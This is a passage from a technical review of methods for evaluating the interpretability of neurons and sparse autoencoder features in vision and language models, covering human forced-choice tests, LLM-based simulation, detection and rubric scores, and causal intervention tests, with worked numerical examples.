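*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a component's example images separately on how clear their theme is and whether they contain several distinct meanings. Separate scores could reveal polysemantic units that pass the forced-choice test. The researchers compared the scores with people's judgments in user studies and report that the scores were often more reliable than the participants.

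### Finding the answer by elimination

A participant can also succeed by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the reference images that excite the unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. For two models from the 2023 study, they replaced the exciting references with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. If people relied only on the exciting images, their accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

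The original accuracies were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve, with a possible gain of 40 points compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Both models achieved about 57 percent of their possible gain. The experiment is good evidence that the three-point difference in the 2023 study means little, but it is not good evidence that ViT-B/32 is more readable.

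### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong image. In both, participants see a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate a feature, and heatmaps that mark where the feature is active. In the first task, they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders and were among the most important for the model's classifications, so they were not a random sample.

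The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained only to classify labelled images, and the other four were "foundation models", trained for more general use.

| Model | Training | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | General | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | General | 79.6 |
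| SigLIP | General | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | General | 71.0 |

People's descriptions also matched the images better and agreed more with one another for ViT-B than for the four similarly sized foundation models. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on other tasks, and concluded that the two are independent. But with only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to be significant. The correlation between pointing and classification accuracy was −0.48, close to the value found across 835 models in 2024.

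The pointing score is meant to average 50 for random clicks, but it gives 50 to a click on a spot of average activity. If a feature is active in one small area, most of the image is below average, so random clicks would score less than 50. This makes the test harder for models with such features. Those models still scored higher, so the scoring rule can't explain why localised features seemed more readable. The 2023 study found no such relationship, perhaps because it used a different task and tested individual units rather than sparse autoencoder features.

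Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score and the least agreement between descriptions. This is a problem for studies that rely on people's impressions. In a small blinded study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models viewed sets of four images generated for 100 random features and rated how clearly each set expressed a shared concept. The paper's method, EnergyDPS, got higher ratings than MACO from every kind of rater. But the raters didn't have to predict a feature's activity on a new image, so the ratings can't show whether the features respond to the concepts the raters saw.

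## Scoring written explanations with language models (since 2023)

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write short explanations of what a component responds to and to test those explanations on new text. They began with single neurons, but most later work concerns sparse autoencoders, which produce far more components than people could judge.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns from the activity of one layer of a larger model. It rewrites each activity vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the two steps as

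*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)ᵢ and *x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Each *f*ᵢ is the activity of one feature, and *d*ᵢ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction *x̂*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions until *x̂* is close to *x* with only a few features active. Some methods penalise activity, much as Murphy and colleagues did for word vectors, and others keep only the *k* largest values.

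A dictionary of three directions for a layer with two units shows how this deals with superposition. The directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For simplicity, *b* and *c* are zero and the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each direction. If the layer's activity is twice the second direction, (−1, 1.73), the three products are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving the code (0, 2, 0), which reproduces the input exactly.

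The scheme depends on sparsity. If the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, the same encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined SAEs in which fewer than 60 features were active at a time, although one dictionary had 131,000 features.

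SAE features are not always the ones a person would choose. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common faults. In feature splitting, a concept such as mathematics splits into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. In feature absorption, a general feature acquires arbitrary exceptions. For example, a feature for words that start with S might stay inactive on *short* because a more specific feature activates instead. The general feature's strongest examples would all start with S, so an explanation based on them would miss the exception.

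Nobody chooses what an SAE feature means, so each one needs an explanation. A single dictionary can have too many features to explain by hand, and researchers often train one dictionary for every layer. At a minute per feature, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to look at a million features.

### Predicting the activity at every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the explaining and the testing. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 first received passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the neuron's activity at each token (a word or piece of a word), and wrote a short explanation. A language model then received the explanation and other passages, without the true activity, and predicted the neuron's activity at every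 token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the true values *t* and the predictions *p*:

*r* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)² Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²].

An invented neuron and a passage of five tokens are enough to show how the score works:

| | the | ship's | captain | sailed | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "people in command" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
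| Predicted from "words about sailing" | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The true values and the first predictions both have a mean of 2. The products of their deviations add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for the true values and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 60/√(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97. The second explanation is too broad. Its predictions have a mean of 4.4, and its score is 36/√(48 × 75.2) ≈ 0.60.

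The first explanation scores 0.97 although it misses the weak activity at *home*, because the correlation depends mostly on the tokens with the strongest activity. The score would also stay the same if every prediction were half as large, so an explanation can score very well without predicting the absolute strength of the activity.

Most of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored poorly. Bills and colleagues found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that the explanation is bad, or that the second model failed to use a good explanation. To help separate these causes, they also scored explanations written by human contractors. Those explanations also scored low in absolute terms, so GPT-4's writing can't be the only problem. But they scored both sets with the same kind of automatic prediction, so the second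 model could still be failing to use good explanations.

People comparing two explanations of a neuron also tended to prefer the one with the higher score, and did so more consistently when the difference in scores was larger. This suggests the score is useful for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't establish how high a score must be before we can rely on an explanation.

As a control, Bills and colleagues scored random directions in the same activity space. These scored worse on average than neurons. Bau and colleagues had found the same pattern when they rotated the units of an image network. The neurons' own axes therefore have some readable structure, even though most neurons score badly.

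The first SAE studies used such scores to argue that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) compared SAE features with neurons, random directions and the components found by principal component analysis and ICA. The SAE features scored highest overall. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) combined automatic scoring with ratings by a person who did not know whether they were rating a neuron or an SAE feature. SAE features scored higher than neurons on both measures. This agreement matters because a language model might happen to be good at explaining whatever SAEs produce, which would raise the automatic scores.

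These early scores usually came from a mix of the passages that activate a component most and passages drawn at random, which Paulo and colleagues call a top-and-random sample. This saves money because random passages alone would hardly ever activate a rare feature. But it also favours explanations that fit only the strongest examples, a weakness that Zimmermann and colleagues had found in tests with images.

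### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed using an explanation to sort texts into those that activate a feature and those that don't. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so knowing when it is active accounts for most of the variation in its values. They estimate that less than 0.01 percent of the relevant texts for a feature activate it. Simulation mainly predicts how strongly the feature activates on these few texts, but a person using an explanation also needs to know where the feature is inactive.

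Paulo and colleagues give their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 texts of 32 tokens each that activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed after each text. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200. Explanations based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be short and specific but miss much of what activates it. Sampling evenly from ten levels of activation can make explanations too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on random examples covered more of a feature's activity, but sometimes fit its strongest texts less well.

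In detection scoring, a second model, the scorer, receives the explanation and a set of texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. It does not have to find the active token. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

The same explanation can score differently on detection and fuzzing. For example, a feature might respond to *the* only before the name of a river. The explanation "the word *the*" would score high on fuzzing, because the scorer can easily reject marks on other words, but close to chance on detection, because almost every inactive text also contains *the*. The explanation "texts about rivers" would score well on detection but worse on fuzzing, because it doesn't include the word that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

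They also tried two scores in which the scorer doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation *z* helps a language model predict a text *x*, compared with a fixed substitute explanation *z*₀:

log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *p*(*x* | *z*₀).

For example, the explanation "cooking instructions" should make a recipe easier to predict. Embedding scoring converts the explanation and the texts into vectors and measures how similar each text's vector is to the explanation's. For both methods, the final score is the probability that a random active text gets a higher value than a random inactive one. If two active texts have values of 3 and 1 and two inactive texts have values of 2 and 0, the active text is higher in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Random values would give a score of 0.5.

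All four methods require less computation than simulation. For 100 texts of 32 tokens, simulation requires 3,200 predicted values, while detection requires 100 decisions. Embedding scoring is the fastest if the embedding model is small. Paulo and colleagues found that replacing a 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the scores.

Of the new scores, fuzzing correlated most with simulation. This makes sense because predicting a sparse feature's activity mostly means finding the few tokens where it isn't zero. Surprisal correlated least with the others, and Paulo and colleagues think its setup could be improved. A fifth score tests explanations of what a feature does to the model's output. It covers features such as one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of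 its input. That feature's detection score was only 0.6, so a low detection score does not prove that a feature has no explainable role.

### What a detection score means

A detection test must deliberately include texts in which the feature is active. If a feature is active in one text in 10,000, a random sample of 100 texts has a 99 percent chance of containing no active texts. A sample without any can't show whether the explanation helps identify them. Zhang and Wang raise this problem for yes-or-no scoring in general, using an invented feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles.

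Adding active texts solves this problem, but the score then overstates how well the explanation would work on ordinary texts. If a scorer recognises 90 percent of active texts and wrongly accepts 5 percent of inactive ones, it is right 92.5 percent of the time on equal numbers of each. In a million ordinary texts, of which 100 are active, the same scorer would accept 90 of the active texts and about 50,000 others, so fewer than one in 500 accepted texts would activate the feature. Detection scores are suitable for comparing explanations, but they do not give the probability that a text matching the explanation will activate the feature.

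These scores also penalize polysemantic features only lightly. If a feature responds equally often to tax law and to violins, the explanation "tax law" covers half the active texts. A scorer that accepts those and rejects all the inactive texts is right 75 percent of the time on a balanced test. If the explainer writes "tax law or violins", the score rises to 100 percent. A high score therefore means that someone can describe when the feature is active, even if the feature has no single meaning.

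Studies also compute the score differently. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, tests with 50 texts that activate the feature, drawn from ten levels of activity, and 50 random texts. Jin and colleagues show the scorer 15 texts and report the share of correct decisions. In one example they print, an explanation about round shapes fits about a third of the texts. A scorer that always answered that no text fits would be right about two thirds of the time on such a set, so a score of 0.92 is less impressive than it would be on a balanced test.

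Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use four active and four inactive texts. They combine the share of active texts accepted, *r*⁺, with the share of inactive texts rejected, *r*⁻, in the harmonic mean

2*r*⁺*r*⁻ / (*r*⁺ + *r*⁻).

This penalises a one-sided explanation more than ordinary accuracy does. "Tax law" would score 2(0.5)(1)/(1.5) ≈ 0.67 rather than 0.75, and an explanation that accepted every text would score zero. A scorer that tossed a coin for each text would average about 0.43. Eight texts are too few to judge any one feature reliably, but Wang and colleagues average over 1,000 features for each method.

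The study compares ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, with SAEs that encode the average activity over a longer passage. The prompt for writing explanations asks for a topic, style or function and tells the model not to look for a trigger token. This suits passage-level features, but many token-level features respond to a particular word, so the prompt rules out the most accurate explanation for them. This instruction may partly explain the passage-level SAEs' higher scores.

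Even a fair detection score covers only one aspect of a dictionary, which can become easier to explain while losing more of what the model represents. Jin and colleagues developed a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption, then tested versions of it with parts removed. The version with the highest interpretability score, 0.987, preserved the language model's output worst, at 0.844 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The complete method scored 0.924 for interpretability and 0.963 for preservation.

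### Purity

Detection tests whether an explanation predicts a feature's activity. Purity works in the other direction, testing whether the feature's strongest activity belongs to the concept in the explanation. *Semantic Regexes* takes purity from Puri and colleagues (2025), who proposed it along with three other scores. One of these, clarity, tests whether texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature.

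*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. A language model labels each natural text in a set 0, 1 or 2 according to how well the text fits the explanation. A program then ranks the texts by the feature's activity and calculates the average precision. For each text that fits, it computes the share of fitting texts among those ranked up to and including that one, then averages these shares.

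If the five highest-ranked texts are about tax, violins, tax, tax and football, and the explanation is "tax law", the fitting texts are in first, third and fourth place. Counting only these three as fitting, the average precision is

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.81.

Purity would be 1 if the three tax texts ranked first. An unrelated text near the top lowers the score more than one near the bottom, whereas detection counts every wrong decision equally. Purity can therefore reveal a second meaning that produces strong activity.

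The score also depends on the mix of texts. If the ranking is unrelated to the explanation, average precision roughly equals the share of texts that fit it, so a purity of 0.6 would be poor if 60 percent of the texts fit and good if 5 percent did. Like detection, purity can be perfect for a polysemantic feature if the explanation lists all its meanings.

### Grading with a rubric

Another approach is to have a language model directly rate how interpretable a feature is on a written scale, or rubric. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus grade from 0 to 3 how well individual texts matched the proposed meaning of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. With more recent rubrics, the model often grades a whole set of examples at once.

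In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o the examples that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a one-sentence description, the type of trigger and a score from 1 to 5. A clear pattern with no exceptions scores 5, a pattern with one or two exceptions scores 4, and a set with no discernible pattern scores 1. Their SAE, which chooses the most relevant layer separately for each token, averaged 4.44, while three other kinds of SAE averaged between 4.15 and 4.25.

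GPT-4o is given no inactive texts and makes no predictions, so this method is an automated version of reading a list of top words. The rubric is useful for finding features whose strongest examples have no common theme, but it can't show that a theme predicts a feature's activity.

Zeng and colleagues also filtered the features before sampling. They kept only those with activity above 15 in at least four texts, then sampled 100 of these for each method, so the features were not a random sample of the whole dictionary. For their own SAE, 5,319 of 16,384 features (32 percent) passed the filter. They call all of these "interpretable", although the filter tests only how strongly and how often a feature is active, and they never showed most of them to GPT-4o.

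Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in a second evaluation by sampling 1,000 features from each complete dictionary and counting all of them. The judge, a DeepSeek model, receives ten strong examples of each feature from different documents, with no indication of which SAE they come from. A feature passes if one concept explains at least six of the examples and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, is enough to explain the pattern. For one of the passage-level SAEs, 34.8 percent of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2 percent for an ordinary SAE.

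With 1,000 features each, chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. But the rubric measures how abstract the features are as well as how readable. A feature that always responds to a semicolon fails, although a person could describe it perfectly. The ordinary SAE's lower figure therefore doesn't mean that people would understand fewer of its features.

### Intruder tests without an explanation

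A score based on a written explanation depends on the explainer, the scorer and the feature. To measure the feature more directly, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*) used the intruder test that Chang and colleagues had devised for topic models. They give a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask it to find the intruder. If the activating texts have something recognisable in common, the model can do this without a written explanation.

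This prevents a feature from scoring badly only because the explainer missed the pattern or described it clumsily. The judge can still miss the pattern, and the result still depends on which texts the judge is given.

Listing a feature's meanings also can't satisfy the intruder test. With the tax law and violins feature, the judge might see four active texts drawn at random and an intruder about football. If all four are about the same subject (a probability of 1/8), the intruder is obvious. If they split two and two (3/8), the intruder is still the only text on its subject. If they split three and one (1/2), two texts are the only ones on their subjects, and the judge has to guess between them. Even a judge who recognises every subject would therefore be right only 75 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in a detection test with the explanation "tax law or violins".

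That is still a fairly high score for a feature with two unrelated meanings. As with topics and word vectors, the test doesn't cover weaker activity if the active texts all come from the top of the range. Researchers can reduce this problem with little extra work by repeating the test with weakly active texts, because they can reuse the same explanation.

Paulo and Belrose also gave people similar tasks. The language model's scores tended to be high for the features on which people did well, which supports using a model as the judge. But the test does not identify the common property, so a researcher who wants to use a feature still needs a description and has to test it separately.

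### Agreement with people

A study can find that people and a language model agree very often on single questions, such as whether a certain text will activate a feature, but much less on which features are easier to interpret than others. The second kind of agreement is easy to confuse with the first, but it requires their scores to rise and fall together across features.

Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the language models' work on 30 features. Each person wrote explanations from the same active texts, then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. On average, 97.3 percent of a person's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, the language model used as the judge. The correlation between a person's scores and the model's across features averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

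The two figures differ because nearly all the features had high scores. A match of 97.3 percent means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions, but those few are enough to reorder features that are almost tied. The following invented scores, each out of 15, show the effect:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Person | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

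If the answers behind these scores disagree on only two of 75 questions, the match is also 97.3 percent, but the correlation is only 0.61. If the features' scores had ranged from 5 to 15, two disagreements would have left the correlation close to 1. The high match therefore supports using GPT-5-mini to answer single questions, but the correlation better indicates how far it can replace people in ranking features of similar quality.

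With only 30 features, the estimate is also imprecise, and an observed correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value between about 0.52 and 0.87. People and the model judged the same 15 texts for each feature, so a feature that happened to get easy texts was easy for both. Their scores might have agreed less if they had judged different texts. But the people wrote their own explanations, which makes this a stronger test of the whole procedure than if they had used the model's.

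*ScopeSAE* checks GPT-4o's rubric grades against human grades for the same 100 features. The grades were identical for 91 percent of the features, one point apart for 7 percent and two points apart for 2 percent, an average difference of 0.11 points. Even if every disagreement had gone in the same direction, the average grade would have shifted by less than the 0.19 points that separate the two best methods.

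Two judges are more likely to give the same grade by chance when most features get a 4 or a 5. For example, if each judge independently gave 60 percent of features a 5, 30 percent a 4 and 10 percent a 3, they would agree on 46 percent. Agreement of 91 percent is much higher, so it is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do. But Zeng and colleagues report neither the correlation nor a measure corrected for chance, so we can't tell how well the judges agreed about the few features with low grades.

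Their evidence on trigger types is weaker. GPT-4o assigned 33 percent of the features to single words or word families, and people assigned 31 percent. For concepts expressed in different words, the figures were 38 and 42 percent. These totals could be similar even if GPT-4o and people had put different features in each category.

A person and a model can also agree on what the examples have in common and both be wrong. Jin and colleagues score predictions against the true activity, so a shared misconception would lower both scores. The rubric study has no such outside check.

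Some studies compare the scores of two language models. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the two models' scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 for five kinds of SAE, and both models ranked the five kinds in the same order. This shows that the results don't depend on one judge, though two models from the same company may share biases that people don't have.

The identical order is also less informative than it seems, because four of the five kinds of SAE had similar average scores, between 0.912 and 0.924 with GPT-5-mini. When Jin and colleagues trained each of these four kinds five times from different random starts, the averages were all between 0.930 and 0.931, with overlapping margins of error, so the differences that both judges had ranked largely disappeared. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as which example texts to draw affected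 scores more than the kind of SAE did.

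## Testing whether a description holds when the model is changed or used (since 2023)

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business, finance and competition. The description "business competition" would predict its activity quite well, but the feature makes the model more likely to output words about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" link the two topics, though the activating sentences alone would not have revealed the feature's effect on output.

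Detection and simulation scores measure only how well a description predicts when a component is active. A description can score well and still be wrong about what the component does, because later layers may not use its activity or may use it for something else. Researchers therefore change the component's activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as described. They also try using components for practical tasks.

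### Errors in the best neuron explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, which Bills and colleagues had published. To favor the explanations, they sampled 300 from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, about the top 0.6 percent.

The researchers read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the explanation and on nothing else. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and then they put each one in a sentence to see whether the neuron responded. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the explanation.

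The neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered 50 percent of the strings that activated the neurons. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron explained as responding to four-digit years was active on *1959* but not *2003*. Another, explained as responding to colour words, was active on *violet* and *pink* but not *magenta*.

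Huang and colleagues explain how such errors can coexist with a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If a share *n* of all passages contain "2001", the probability that the test includes one among the random passages is

1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*.

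When "2001" appears in one passage out of a thousand, the error goes unnoticed 99.5 percent of the time, even though half of the explanation is wrong.

The test counts any activity above zero, which makes it strict in one respect. Bills and colleagues had claimed only that high-scoring explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so some of the misses may be weak responses that the explanations were never meant to cover. But the zero threshold can't explain the false positives, because it makes a neuron more likely to count as active.

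### Swapping a neuron's activity

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as described. In their example, they test a neuron for years by running the model on "The year after 2000 is", recording the neuron's activity, and inserting that activity while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron supplies the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

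For the experiment, they grouped explanations about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which cover 27 percent of all neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. In each layer, they swapped the activity of the neurons whose explanations scored highest for the concept, from 1 percent of the layer up to all of it. They compared these neurons with random ones and with neurons whose activity most closely tracked the relevant words.

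On most tasks, the neurons chosen based on their explanations had no more effect than random neurons. Those chosen for numbers had more effect than random neurons, but much less than the neurons that tracked the words. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

A correct description could fail this test, because if hundreds of neurons carry the year together, changing one of them may do nothing even if "years" describes it perfectly. The comparison with the word-tracking neurons therefore matters. In the first layer, the best fifth of those neurons accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect, so there were much better neurons to choose, and the explanations didn't help to find them.

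### Raising and removing features

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so putting it into the model changes the output even if no feature has been edited. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares every edit with an unedited reconstruction. Relative to that baseline, removing feature *i*, with activity *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, changes the vector by exactly −*f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, and raising its activity by α changes the vector by α*d*ᵢ.

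Removing a feature tests what it contributes when the model processes ordinary text, but the effect may be small if other features have the same function. Raising the feature's activation gives a clearer effect but puts the model in a state that normal text might never produce.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a feature's description by raising the feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They do this at four strengths, which gives 12 short texts. They repeat the process for two other features chosen at random, then show GPT-4o mini the description and all three sets of texts and ask it to pick the set that fits. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The same strength may barely change the text for one feature and ruin it for another, so they set the strengths by how far each one shifts the model's next-word predictions.

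For comparison, they also ran an input-side test. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activity. This test is easy to pass for a neuron, since a meaningless description would pass about half the time. It is harder for SAE features, because a description fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature.

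The study compared three ways of writing descriptions. The usual method starts from texts that strongly activate the feature. The second multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it promotes most directly. The third raises the feature's activation on 32 random texts and records which tokens gain or lose most. The usual descriptions generally scored higher than the others on the input side and lower on the output side, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percent. Combining all three sources gave the best output scores and, with one exception, the best input scores.

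Even the best output scores were moderate, at about 66 percent for features of the residual stream (the running vector that all layers read and add to) and 45 to 50 percent for features and neurons inside the layers. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognise the right set, it recognised the set about half the time for residual stream features and about a fifth of the time for the others.

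A low score may not mean that the description is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this output score to compare five sources of explanations on two layers in each of three models. On one layer of Gemma-2-27B, all five scored between 33 and 40 percent, close to guessing, while on the other five layers they scored between 57 and 77 percent. When all the sources score poorly on the same layer, the more likely problem is that raising those features doesn't produce recognisable text.

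He and colleagues trained an explainer to prefer explanations that another model could use to write texts that activate the feature. They never rewarded it for describing the feature's effects, yet it had the highest output score on five of the six layers. What activates a feature and what it does are therefore related, and a more precise description of the first can also be more informative about the second.

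### FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, report four scores for every description instead of one. Besides clarity and purity, they include responsiveness, which tests whether the feature is more active on natural texts that express the concept than on other natural texts, and faithfulness, which is the output-side score. The model continues random texts with the feature set to several different strengths, and a language model counts how many continuations express the concept. If *R*₀ is the share with the feature set to zero and *R*max the largest share at any strength, then

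faithfulness = max(*R*max − *R*₀, 0) / (1 − *R*₀).

If 2 percent of continuations mention cooking when the feature is set to zero and 27 percent do at the best strength, faithfulness is (0.27 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.26.

On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over 1,000 randomly chosen components were as follows:

| Component | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
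| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The other three scores look fairly good, but the neurons have almost none of the described effect. The formula keeps the best result from several strengths, so chance alone tends to push the score slightly above zero, and 0.01 is hard to distinguish from no effect.

However, the gap between neurons and SAE features is less meaningful than it seems. Puri and colleagues multiply a neuron's current activity by various factors, but set an SAE feature to multiples of its highest observed activity. A neuron that is nearly inactive on a random text stays nearly inactive after multiplication, so the intervention on it is much weaker. The score also doesn't detect neurons that suppress a concept or measure whether the continuations still make sense.

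SAE features had lower clarity partly because their descriptions were too loose. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt", and texts about belts don't activate it.

FADE also confirms that the best description depends on what is being tested. Descriptions based on a feature's direct effect on the output tokens had the highest faithfulness, 0.29, but a clarity of only 0.38. In the same comparison, Puri and colleagues' descriptions from activating texts scored 0.21 for faithfulness and 0.57 for clarity. Elsewhere the paper gives the faithfulness of the same descriptions as 0.17, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

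### Scoring both ends of a feature

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, write three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. Each description has its own score.

For the input score, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not. If the feature is active on 80 percent of the first set and inactive on 60 percent of the second, the score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.69. A description passes only if both shares are at least 80 percent, so this one fails because it is too broad.

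For the output score, the researchers take texts in which the feature is already active, raise it further at the token where it is strongest, and record how the model's score for each possible next token changes. They keep the 30 largest increases and the 30 largest decreases. A language model then marks the tokens that fit the output description. The score is

(total increase of fitting tokens − total decrease of fitting tokens) / total increase of all kept tokens.

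An invented feature for cats with only four affected tokens shows the effect of the subtraction:

| Token | Change | Fits "affectionate words" | Fits "words for describing animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cute | +3 | yes | yes |
| lovely | +2 | yes | yes |
| furry | +1 | no | yes |
| fierce | −2 | no | yes |

"Affectionate words" scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The broader description covers every increase but also a token that the feature suppresses, so it scores (6 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.67. The pass mark is 0.5. An earlier version of the score had no subtraction, so vague descriptions could easily do well.

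For the third score, a language model reads both descriptions and the evidence for them, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. A rating of 4 or 5 passes.

An agent (a language model that chooses its next experiments) revises the descriptions for up to ten rounds. The share of 250 features that passed all three tests rose from 8 to 80 percent. That overstates the improvement, because the agent revised the descriptions to raise the same scores that measured its success. A second language model gave the same verdict in 87 percent of cases for the output and 80 percent for the connection, but it judged the same evidence. Testing the final descriptions on new prompts would show whether they are better or only fitted to the evidence.

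Another agent had less success. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that 38 percent of the explanations generated by Delphi, software from Paulo and colleagues, fail, sometimes because they misidentify features that mainly affect the output. Their own agent could run causal experiments but only matched Delphi's scores. They ask whether the agent wasn't good enough or the scores can't reflect better explanations.

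Liu and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both had passed testing. The two descriptions had the same meaning for 29 percent of the features. For 64 percent, the meanings differed but seemed connected, as in a feature that responds to *tourism* and promotes *Malibu* and *Kauai*. The remaining 7 percent had no evident connection, as in a feature that responds to *progress* and promotes British forms such as *whilst*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had sorted 100 features by hand and found similar input and output descriptions for 41 percent. Both studies suggest that a single label usually leaves out part of what a feature does.

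The split between connected and unconnected features is less certain. Two of the researchers labelled 40 features independently and agreed on 70 percent of them. It would also help to know how often the judge accepts a connection between one feature's input and another feature's output.

### Tasks with known features

These tests start with a component and check whether its description is right, while others start with a concept or task and check whether a dictionary contains the components needed for it.

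In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested SAEs on a task that was already well understood. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with *Mary*. The answer depends on the names and their order, so the researchers used labelled examples to build a dictionary with directions for these properties. They then compared the SAEs with this dictionary on how well each approximated the model's activity, controlled its answers and could be interpreted. The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, but the labelled dictionary controlled the model better.

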